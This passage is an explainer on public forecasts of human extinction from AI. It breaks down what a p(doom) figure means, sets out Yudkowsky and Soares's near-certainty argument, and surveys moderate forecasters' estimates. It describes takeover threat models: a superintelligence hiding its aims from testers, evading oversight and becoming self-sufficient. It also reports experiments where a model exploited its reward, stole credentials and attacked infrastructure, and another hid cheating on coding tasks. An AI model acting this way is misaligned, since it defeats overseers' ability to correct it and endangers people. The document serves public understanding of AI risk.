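# Public forecasts of human extinction from AI, and their uncertainty about scaling

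## What a forecast of human extinction from AI states

A forecast of human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability someone assigns to advanced AI systems killing everyone or nearly everyone. Researchers, company executives, survey respondents and experienced forecasters have published a growing number of these forecasts since 2022, and their estimates vary widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios news explainer, lists views ranging from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% to AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

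The figures are usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". There is no standard way to calculate one. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the field, each reflects one person's judgement of how soon capable AI will arrive, how hard it will be to control, how well governments will cope and what might go wrong, and there are no past cases to check it against.

To interpret a p(doom) figure, a reader needs to know what counts as doom, the date by which it must happen, any condition that must be met first, and which person or group the probability belongs to. Most public disputes over p(doom) leave at least one of these unspecified.

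### Where the public forecasts came from

The earliest known use of the term p(doom) is a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and the risks of future technology. L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, citing a 2023 New York Times article, credits the term to a Boston programmer and adds that the computer researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky reportedly popularised it later. The programmer, Tim Tyler, was a sceptic writing about prophecies of doom in general. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and one of his guesses was that frightening people is good marketing.

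For more than a decade the term stayed mostly among forum users and AI researchers, but in 2023 it spread more widely. In March, OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available to the public, and Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google over his fears about the technology.

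On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted a text short enough that people who found it awkward to voice such worries could sign it and see who else had. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei). Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, also signed, as did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Meta's leaders did not sign. The Los Angeles Times ran its story, *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), under a headline asking whether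 the statement was a marketing ploy.

The sentence describes an outcome but omits the probability, date and conditions that a forecast needs, so people with very different estimates could sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, put his own estimate above 80% later that year, while Hassabis has said only that the probability is above zero. Less than two weeks after publication, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited the warning as grounds for global governance of AI and said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that this presented a call for attention as the uniform assessment of a deeply divided community.

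Public discussion turned to numerical estimates in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. By October, the economist and columnist Tim Harford was describing the term "P(doom)" as "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026).

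### The AI systems that forecasters have in mind

The forecasts concern systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger himself rates the risk from today's models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and Axios cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Forecasters worry about what current systems might become, so it helps to know how they work.

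A language model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In its first training, usually called pretraining, a computer gives it enormous amounts of text, has it predict each next word or fragment of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation more probable. To predict well, the model has to pick up a good deal of grammar, fact and reasoning. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions followed well. They also use reinforcement learning, in which they have the model make many attempts at tasks such as solving maths problems or fixing faulty programs, and adjust the numbers to make the successful attempts more likely. The finished model can hold a conversation and, with the right software, run programs, browse the web and carry out long tasks by itself.

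"Scaling" means improving such a model by spending more computing power and data on it, and people use the word for three different things:

- More first training: a bigger network, more text, a longer run.
- More training by trial and reward: more tasks and more attempts at each.
- More computing while answering: the network stays the same, but it writes out longer working before it answers, or makes many attempts of which the software keeps the best.

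Many companies now sell the last of these as a setting that the customer can turn up or down. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Julian Kauk, a psychologist at Jena, asked 241 language models, at every reasoning setting each one offers, for the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disempowerment. More reasoning barely moved the models' best guesses, though it raised the upper end of the ranges they gave.

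People who doubt scaling often doubt it in only one of the three meanings. Someone who thinks that first training is running out of text may still expect a lot from trial and reward. Others doubt all three and expect that dangerous AI would need a new paradigm, a way of building AI as different from today's language models as those are from earlier AI.

Forecasters expect scaling, or a new paradigm, to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". AGI is the lesser milestone of roughly matching people across a wide range of tasks. Neither has a sharp threshold, and a system might become dangerous before it reaches either. Jakub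 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in an essay excerpted in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* that an AI "just needs to surpass enough" human abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, and need not match all of them.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard because training by trial and reward strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, which may differ from what the developers wanted. Financial Express describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model in an environment whose reward system it could exploit. In later simulated tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its assigned task. This happened in a controlled setting and was far less serious than extinction, but forecasters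 worry about the same kind of failure in a system that people can no longer stop.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research faster. It mostly affects the dates in a forecast. Forecasters who expect it can predict superintelligence within a few years even if today's models look far from it, while those who expect limited computing power or slow experiments to stall this process tend to give later dates. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement.

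### The outcome

Extinction strictly means that no humans are left, but a forecasting contest needs a threshold that someone could check. The organisers of a 2022 tournament between subject experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of accurate short-range predictions) counted fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction. They also asked about "catastrophe", the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* notes that Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades, so perhaps nothing in recorded history qualifies as a catastrophe. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, explains that they asked about both outcomes separately and for many different dates.

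In disempowerment, unlike extinction, humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this need not begin with a disaster. People could hand over one decision after another until they have no realistic way of taking them back, and might be prosperous throughout. They also list a third endpoint, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover.

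A forecaster has to believe more to predict extinction than to predict disempowerment, because an argument for extinction must also explain why people all over the planet, in very different circumstances, would all fail to survive or adapt. It would therefore be odd to give the two outcomes the same probability. The LessWrong post *Taboo P(doom)* criticizes people for routinely doing something close to this by asking for a single figure that covers both.

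The practice of grouping extinction with other catastrophes has academic roots. According to the review *Extinction of the human species*, Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. The best-known survey question for AI researchers likewise combines extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction, but Axios reports that some people also include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society.

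Amodei's often-repeated 10% to 25% is his estimate of the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). The estimate combines the risk from models that go wrong by themselves with the risk from people, organisations or states that misuse them. Headlines that turn it into a one-in-four chance of extinction misstate his forecast.

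### The horizon

Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), another LessWrong post, begins by listing things the term can refer to. The list includes the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after someone builds AGI, or shortly after someone builds superintelligence, along with about ten others. The same person can assign these very different probabilities.

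A forecast's time horizon is easily lost. Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post accurately but, a few lines later, restated it as a chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030, which shortens Hubinger's ten years to about four. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by 2030 and about 54% by 2100. Few forecasters believe the rate is even, since they expect most of the danger around the arrival of superintelligence, but the calculation shows roughly how much the date can change the probability. The survey question for AI researchers gives no date.

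### The condition

Some forecasts hold only if something else happens first. The title of the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is one, and the "if" is easy to overlook. To get from a conditional forecast to an unconditional one, a forecaster has to say how likely the condition is:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence) × P(extinction if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(extinction without it)

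all for the same horizon. Take someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years, and a 50% chance that it would kill everyone within that time. Her unconditional figure is 20%, plus whatever small amount she assigns to weaker AI doing the same. Hubinger's figure has no stated condition, so it should already include his doubts about whether superintelligence arrives in time, and his figure for a world where it does arrive is presumably higher.

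Forecasters also often don't specify whether they assume that companies and governments will carry on as they are or will react once the danger becomes plain. A forecast that assumes no change is a warning, while one that assumes a reaction is closer to a prediction.

### Whose number it is

Hubinger gave his own estimate, and Anthropic has not adopted it. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon and omitted "more than." A person can also sincerely give two different estimates. Hinton has put the risk above 50% based on his own reasoning, and at 10% to 20% after accounting for the disagreement of other informed people.

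A group's forecast can differ greatly depending on whether the median or the mean is reported. The 1,321 AI researchers who answered the survey question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%, while the middle 90% of his language models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, with a median of 10%. He doubts that the models' agreement counts for much as independent judgement, since it probably echoes what people, including the survey's respondents, had already written.

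With the four parts filled in, figures that look opposed can turn out to fit together:

- "90% if anyone builds superintelligence" and "5% by 2050" are consistent if the second forecaster sees about a one-in-eighteen chance of anyone building it by 2050.
- "25% that AI goes catastrophically wrong" and "2% that AI kills everyone" can come from the same person, if most of the disasters she has in mind leave survivors.
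- "0.5% by 2036" and "5% by 2126" describe the same constant yearly risk.

When asked in October 2026 whether humans might not be around in ten years, Soares put it at "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*. This is consistent with the title of his book, which sounds stronger, if he thinks it more likely than not that someone will build superintelligence within those ten years.

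## The view that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligence in the near future, it will almost certainly kill everyone. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Soares, a former Google and Microsoft engineer, joined in 2014 and is now its president. They make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and call for an immediate halt to work on superintelligence. Soares has since repeated the argument in many interviews.

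### What they call near-certain

In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Soares said that the most likely result of creating superintelligence is that everyone dies. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, he said that building it soon would be "a death sentence" if developers use "anything remotely like modern methods" and understand AI about as poorly as they do now. "Death sentence" is the stronger phrase, because a "most likely" outcome could have a probability of 60%, and few people would call a 60% risk a death sentence.

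The claim therefore depends on AI being built with current methods and today's limited understanding. It would not apply to a superintelligence built after people had learned to choose an AI's aims reliably. Soares supports developing AI in careful stages under full human control, according to Telepolis' *Ekspert AI*, a Polish news report.

Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure when superintelligence will arrive or what kind of AI it will be. In *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that it is unclear where the point of no return lies, and they define AI broadly enough to cover systems other than language models in case someone finds a new method. They also don't claim to know how people would die. The second part of the book tells one story of an extinction, but they present it only as an example because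 they think the outcome is easier to predict than the path to it.

### Developers grow AI systems

The argument starts from what AI companies are trying to make. In Bateman and Soares's *Will AI Kill Us All?* (2025), a podcast interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares points out that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI set out to make AI that exceeds people at every mental task, not chatbots. The host replies that many people see this stated goal as publicity for investors, but Soares takes it at face value. The companies also want systems that act by themselves. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, describes the demand for "AI employees" that can work as independently as human ones.

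Soares says that developers grow such systems rather than craft them. Engineers write the training program and understand roughly how it works, but they don't write the network it produces, and they can't tell from inspecting that network why it behaves as it does. A programmer can find and change the line that makes an ordinary program do something harmful, but no such line exists when a model tries to escape from a laboratory test.

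On Clearer Thinking, Soares gives two examples of developers who knew what they wanted from a model but had only imprecise tools for getting it. When a version of ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI could not remove the habit directly, so it added a written instruction telling the model to stop, which by Soares's account largely failed. When Elon Musk thought his company's chatbot, Grok, was too "woke", the company retrained it a little, and it began calling itself Hitler.

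### Training produces aims that nobody chose

In this argument, an AI's "aims" are the outcomes its behavior steers toward, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for good performance during training, and that many different aims would produce the same performance.

A chatbot that developers reward for each thumbs-up from a user can earn approval both by helping people and by flattering them. If nobody in the training data is mentally fragile, helping and flattering may never conflict, so the data can't determine which of them the system learns. Soares thinks current systems pick up shallow drives toward such stand-ins for the intended goal.

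His main comparison is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sweet and fatty food. That taste led our ancestors to eat fairly well because rich food was scarce, but now that people have invented Oreos and Doritos, it damages their health. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarizes their point by saying that evolution "aimed" at reproduction and ended up with people who want to become film stars, reach enlightenment or take a vow of celibacy. Nobody could have predicted those desires just from knowing that evolution selected for reproduction.

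This is also why it doesn't reassure Soares that ChatGPT and Claude are mostly helpful, or that newer models behave better than older ones. He imagines someone observing early humans and considering two theories. One is that humans care about having as many descendants as possible. The other is that they care about things that merely happen to lead to descendants, and will invent birth control once they can. Both theories predict that cleverer early humans have more children, so observing this doesn't favor either one. Similarly, a model that shares its developers' aims would look helpful today, and so would a model with odd aims that overlap with theirs in training.

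Soares thinks chatbots' conversations with people who are becoming psychotic can help tell the theories apart, because the theories predict different behavior there. Asked in the abstract whether to tell such a person to get some sleep or that he is the chosen one, the models choose sleep. In actual conversations, some of them have encouraged the delusion, even though their developers were trying to prevent it. Soares cites these cases because, in his view, they show that a system can state the right answer and still do something else, not as proof that AI does more harm than good. According to the Polish report, he draws the same lesson from an Anthropic model that cheated on programming tasks and hid it. If he is right, making models more intelligent will improve their knowledge of what people want without making them pursue it.

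The evidence from edge cases is only suggestive, and Soares does not rely on it alone. He also argues that the method developers use to adjust a network gives no reason to expect it to acquire the aims they intended. His historical example is evolution, another step-by-step process of improvement, whose products came to pursue things other than what it selected for.

### Few aims leave room for people

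It may not be obvious why an AI with odd aims would kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a series of stories, which Alexander recounts, about Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to maximize user engagement.

- In the simplest version, which the authors themselves call unrealistically simple, Mink becomes superintelligent and gets exactly the aim its makers trained for. It keeps people in cages and makes them chat all day and express delight.
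- With one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners to real ones. It kills all humans and talks to AIs that it has designed to be perfectly engaged.
- With a somewhat larger one, certain strange strings of text set off Mink's sense of engagement more strongly than any conversation does, much as opioids set off human pleasure. Mink spends eternity having other AIs send it those strings.
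- In the oddest version, Mink comes to prefer angry partners, for no reason that anyone could have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is no stranger than peacocks evolving enormous useless tails.

People survive in the first version only because Mink needs them, and a small change in its tastes removes that need. The authors expect a real system to have many such complications. Most possible aims don't involve humans, or involve something the system could get more of by replacing them.

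On this view, an AI would kill people without hating them. It would need land, energy and materials for its own ends, and in Soares's phrase "we die as a side effect". In Darik News' *Експерт по AI спря да спестява за пенсия*, a Bulgarian report on an October 2026 interview, he compares this to a large construction project that destroys animals' habitats, though that is not its purpose. The same report gives his other reason, that people could turn out to be an obstacle. They might switch the AI off or take back the resources it uses, and a system pursuing almost any aim does better if nobody can interfere.

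### A superintelligence would win

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think humanity could defend itself against a superintelligence. The publisher's summary of their book says the contest "wouldn't even be close". In one of the book's parables, gods play a board game in which each has sponsored a family of species. The god of the early humans announces that it is about to win. The others can't see how, because its apes have no claws, armor or poison, and one of them objects that no animal can think its way into orbit. Two million years later the apes walk on the Moon. The lesson is that people who judge a creature by its physical equipment will underestimate what it can obtain through intelligence.

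The older reply to this view was that an AI is only a program, which people could keep away from the internet and machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares still spend part of a chapter on ingenious ways an AI could get around such barriers. Alexander found this part almost pointless, since developers now routinely connect their models to the internet and investors will compete to build automated factories.

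A clever AI would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so killing them too early would stop the machines it runs on. Esposito (2026), in *A former Google engineer is so sure AI will destroy humanity*, quotes Nate Soares as saying that the real question is "how does it become self-sufficient", rather than how it kills us. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* describes the sequence he fears, in which the system evades human oversight, improves its own abilities and sets up infrastructure that works without people. It can then reshape the planet for its own purposes, which might leave it uninhabitable.

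The claim that a superintelligence would defeat humanity needs more support under some definitions of superintelligence than others. Soares usually defines it as AI better than the best human at every mental task. Such a system might conceivably still lose, so under his definition the claim is empirical. The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system would win by definition, so the uncertainty is instead about whether and when anyone will build one.

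### Nobody gets a second attempt

New technologies usually fail at first, and engineers learn most of what they know about safety by studying those failures and improving their designs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this process doesn't work for superintelligence, because the first failure would kill the engineers along with everyone else.

Developers can test weaker systems, but a weaker system lacks the options that would reveal its aims, just as early humans couldn't have shown a preference for Doritos. Tests are also unreliable if the system knows it is being tested. In the Mink stories, the chatbot tells its makers throughout training that it wants to have good conversations with people, because saying so keeps them happy. It might even believe this, as someone who had never heard of opioids could honestly say she didn't want them. The difference between what the system says it wants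 and what it actually wants appears only once it is powerful enough to act on its aims, when it can no longer be corrected.

So developers would have to get a superintelligence's aims right the first time, using a method that doesn't let them choose those aims, after practising only on systems that differ from it in the respect that matters most. In another podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), Soares compares the problem to computer security, where a defense that holds against ordinary users can fail once a clever attacker looks for a gap. He concludes that alignment is close to impossible at present.

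### The figures

The 95% to 99% probability sometimes given as MIRI's view is Alexander's estimate on Astral Codex Ten. He calls the organization "kind of cagey" about its own probability and says it "seems to be" in that range. He quotes no number from either of the book's authors, and neither its title nor the phrase "death sentence" includes a percentage.

This argument makes extinction nearly certain only if each of its three steps is very likely: the first superintelligence has the wrong aims, those aims lead it to act in ways that would kill everyone, and nobody can stop it. For the combined probability to reach 95%, each step must average about 98.3%, given the ones before it. For 99%, each must average about 99.7%. If each step were 90% likely, the result would be about 73%, which is still terrifying but not nearly certain.

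Soares's own estimate is the "more than 50%" he gave in October 2026 to Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, in an interview for Thompson's series *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*. Newspapers in several countries picked it up, and they agree on his words but not on the question he was asked. According to Business Today, Thompson asked only whether humans might not be around in ten years. According to the Bulgarian report, he asked whether the chance of that was above 50%, and Soares agreed. If the Bulgarian report is right, Thompson chose the 50% figure and Soares said only that his own estimate was higher. Either way, we can't tell from his answer how far above 50% his estimate is.

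The forecast also implies that Soares expects superintelligence fairly soon and doubts that governments will prevent it. If superintelligence would kill everyone with 95% probability and nothing else is likely to do so, a chance above 50% of extinction within ten years requires a chance above roughly 53% that someone builds superintelligence in that time. But Soares told Thompson, "I don't think it's inevitable," and added that he does everything he can to stop it.

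Much of the coverage concerned Soares's retirement savings. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, by his own account, he has paid nothing for about ten years into the retirement account he opened at Google. This suggests he is sincere, but it tells us little about the 50%. He stopped paying in around 2016, long before he gave this forecast, and even someone who expected extinction to take several decades would have reason not to save for old age.

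### The halt they propose

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, and they want to prevent that. Soares told Thompson that the solution "is to not build the thing that would kill everybody". According to Mint, he wants to stop the training of general-purpose systems but continue narrower work, such as AI for cancer research or safer self-driving cars.

He doesn't think people have to share his near-certainty to support this. In The Great Simplification's *TGS 203 Nate Soares Transcript* (2025), he imagines an aircraft without landing gear that nobody would board, even though its crew plan to build the gear during the flight and think they have an 80% chance of succeeding. He adds that even the optimists among the people building AI put the chance that it kills everyone at around 10%. On this reasoning, whether the chance is 10% or 95% makes little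 difference to what governments should do.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI worked out what a halt could look like in a report of November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that it last until AI development can go ahead without the risk of extinction and the other catastrophic dangers they list. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty between the United States and China that other countries would join later. It sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a model:

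- Above 10²² operations, an international technical body monitors the training, and inspectors from both countries must approve it.
- Above 10²³, further training of an existing model is illegal.
- Above 10²⁴, all training is illegal, although the technical body can authorize specialized exceptions, for instance for medical purposes.

According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ban would therefore begin at less than a tenth of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and no company could legally repeat any of those 30 runs. The limit on further training matters because companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to improve existing models. In the version of the treaty in the book's supplement, all training of models that exist when the treaty takes effect counts against this lower limit.

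Inspectors can't easily find software, so the treaty mostly controls chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, which leaves few places to watch. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or the equivalent, about half a million dollars' worth in 2025, would have to move them to monitored facilities. A well-funded university laboratory has roughly that many. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips, because either would let people do more with the hardware they are still allowed to keep.

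Enforcement against countries that refuse would start with trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. If these failed, members could use targeted cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence, subject to later review. Yudkowsky and Soares justify this severity by comparison with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring them. The world has survived those failures, but they think it would not survive one superintelligence. They write in the draft treaty for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that a country building one would be about as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. They also argue that the country building it would die too, so no one has an interest in winning the race, and they therefore hope that rivals could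 agree.

They describe the numbers in the draft as guesses, and admit that they are not experts in international law.

### Why they reject a moderate message

Many people who worry about AI, including Alexander, think a catastrophe is possible but not the most likely outcome. They favor partial measures: keeping companies transparent, helping the more responsible ones stay competitive, and studying how models work so that people can respond to the danger once it becomes clearer. In Alexander's comparison, MIRI sees these measures as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. If the probability of death is above 90%, lowering it by a few points is not worth much, and MIRI thinks the achievable gains in regulation and research are orders of magnitude too small.

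Waiting for clarity makes sense only if it will arrive in time, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will. If the first unmistakable failure kills everyone, there will be no obvious moment to switch from modest measures to drastic ones. They write in the supplement that they don't recommend a gradual approach, in which governments would at first only make a shutdown possible, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

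MIRI also disagrees with the moderates about persuasion. Moderates believe that a measured tone keeps governments, universities and companies willing to listen. MIRI believes that the public is tired of tested phrases and might respond to someone who states the case plainly. It thinks that telling people there is "some risk" while expecting everyone to die would misstate the forecast and ask for too little. Alexander thinks both camps are sincere, and notes that each also considers its own message the better publicity.

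MIRI is more flexible about the route to a treaty than about the message. In its summary, it expects the United States and China to begin with small steps, such as promising not to use AI against each other's critical infrastructure, setting up secure channels between officials and announcing large training runs in advance, with binding limits coming later. To the objection that governments lack the will, MIRI replies that policies often lack support until they suddenly gain it, and lists an alarming near miss as one event that might change governments' minds. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably welcome the change, but according to Alexander they don't expect enough of a warning to be comfortable waiting for one.

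## The view that the odds are between one in ten and one in two

Many people who accept much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument still think humanity will probably survive, or that its chances are about even. Most of them work or have worked on AI safety, several of them at the companies that build the most capable models. Their public estimates of the chance of extinction, or of something comparably bad, mostly fall between 10% and 50%.

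### The individual forecasts

Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. He gave no upper limit, so his actual estimate could be 12% or 40%. He did not explain how he thought extinction would happen, according to the Bahraini news site GDN Online.

Samuel Marks also replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation post, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reports. He leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems whose work people can't fully check. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", that this could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned. His post shows that the worry is common at Anthropic, but he gave no number, so we can't tell whether he would say 5% or 50%.

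Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in August 2025 that there is a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity (DNA India, *Will Artificial Intelligence wipe out humanity?*). Fortune (2026) gives the same figure over three decades. Hinton also told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, and Axios quotes him as adding, "They're just giving you their gut feeling."

Dario Amodei puts the odds of a civilization-scale catastrophe, which need not mean extinction, at 10% to 25%. Fortune quotes him as saying there is a 25% chance that the future goes "really, really badly", but inserts "i.e., our existence" after "the future", which makes his forecast about extinction.

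Alex Turner, who researched alignment at Google DeepMind until June 2026, has given two estimates. *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater* (Turner 2025) puts the chance of extinction due to AGI at "at least" 10%, which he called a considered feeling that he had not derived rigorously. At a conference in New Delhi in 2026, he said one in three. According to NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, this was the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years without anyone instructing it to. But *Sounding the Alarm*, from NDTV Profit, part of the same media group, reports that he gave one in three as the chance of extinction or "a catastrophic derailment of civilisation", and that he described the number as intuitive. If the second report is right, his probability of extinction alone is lower than one in three, and he may have changed his mind less since 2025 than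 the two figures suggest.

Nikola Jurkovic gives the highest figure of the group. He works at METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for serious risks. In an open letter to his family, posted on X on 26 November 2026, he said he thinks the chance that humanity is "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 is about one in two without "a substantial deliberate slowdown" of the most advanced AI development (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) omits both the slowdown condition and the possibility of disempowerment.

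Jurkovic also gave a 5% to 20% chance that people will be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, either because an AI system has taken over or because something has badly disrupted everyday life. He presents all these numbers as personal assessments and has acknowledged that he sees higher risks than many of his peers do.

| Forecaster | Probability | Outcome | Horizon | Condition |
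|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years, from September 2026 | None stated |
| Samuel Marks | No figure | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly the next few years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity | Thirty years, according to Fortune | None stated |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of human civilization | None stated | None stated |
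| Alex Turner, 2025 | At least 10% | Extinction due to AGI | None stated | None stated |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | About 33% | AI kills humanity, or (NDTV Profit) also derails civilization | Ten years | "It depends on what we do next" |
| Nikola Jurkovic | About 50% | AI destroys or disempowers humanity | End of 2030 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

These forecasts cover different periods, so they differ more than their percentages suggest. If the risk were spread evenly over time, Hinton's 10% to 20% over thirty years would be between 0.35% and 0.75% a year. Turner's one in three over ten years would be about 4% a year, and Jurkovic's 50% would be about 16% a year. Nobody in the group thinks the risk is spread evenly, and Jurkovic's outcome is easier to reach than Hinton's, but their forecasts are still much further apart than 10–20% and 50% suggest.

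Estimates also depend on the outcome being forecast. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (Borel and Rothschild, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 20%, and the chance of some sort of catastrophe at about 70%. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, said in an interview reported by Fortune (2023) that the chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die is 10% to 20%, but that the chance of "doom" shortly after AI reaches human level is up to 50%. Depending on which figure a reader picks, either man could seem to be a moderate or to think disaster is at least as likely as not.

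### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed people who were about to attend. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for people who lead work on extinction and comparable risks. The survey asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 attendees agreed to let their answers be published.

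Their median answer was 25% and their mean 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, close to the range of the individual forecasts above. Nine people (15%) gave 70% or more, which pulled the mean up.

The question doesn't mention AI, and one respondent said most of his probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded futures in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. So the median of 25% covers several bad outcomes, and the same people would presumably have given a lower figure for AI killing everyone.

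The forecast also covers more than seventy years, and most respondents expect powerful AI early in that period. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave a 50% chance of it by 2033. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), and expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in the risk estimates. The respondents must therefore disagree mostly about what happens once such systems exist.

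The guest list shaped the result. People who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in reducing it, and the organizers cautioned that the sample was self-selected. One critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another said a balanced meeting would include the strongest dissenters from three groups: MIRI, campaigners for a pause, and academic machine learning researchers. People from MIRI would probably have raised the median, and academics would probably have lowered it. An organizer accepted that the attendees leaned toward one cluster of views, but thought the critics overstated how much the meeting's reading material had influenced the answers.

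The respondents don't all fear the same thing, either. Of the 59, 43 wanted more money and effort to go to the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example to create a permanent authoritarian state. On average, they wanted slightly less to go to the risk of takeover by a misaligned AI, the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Their answers may reflect how well funded each area already is more than how likely they think each outcome is.

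### The reasons they share

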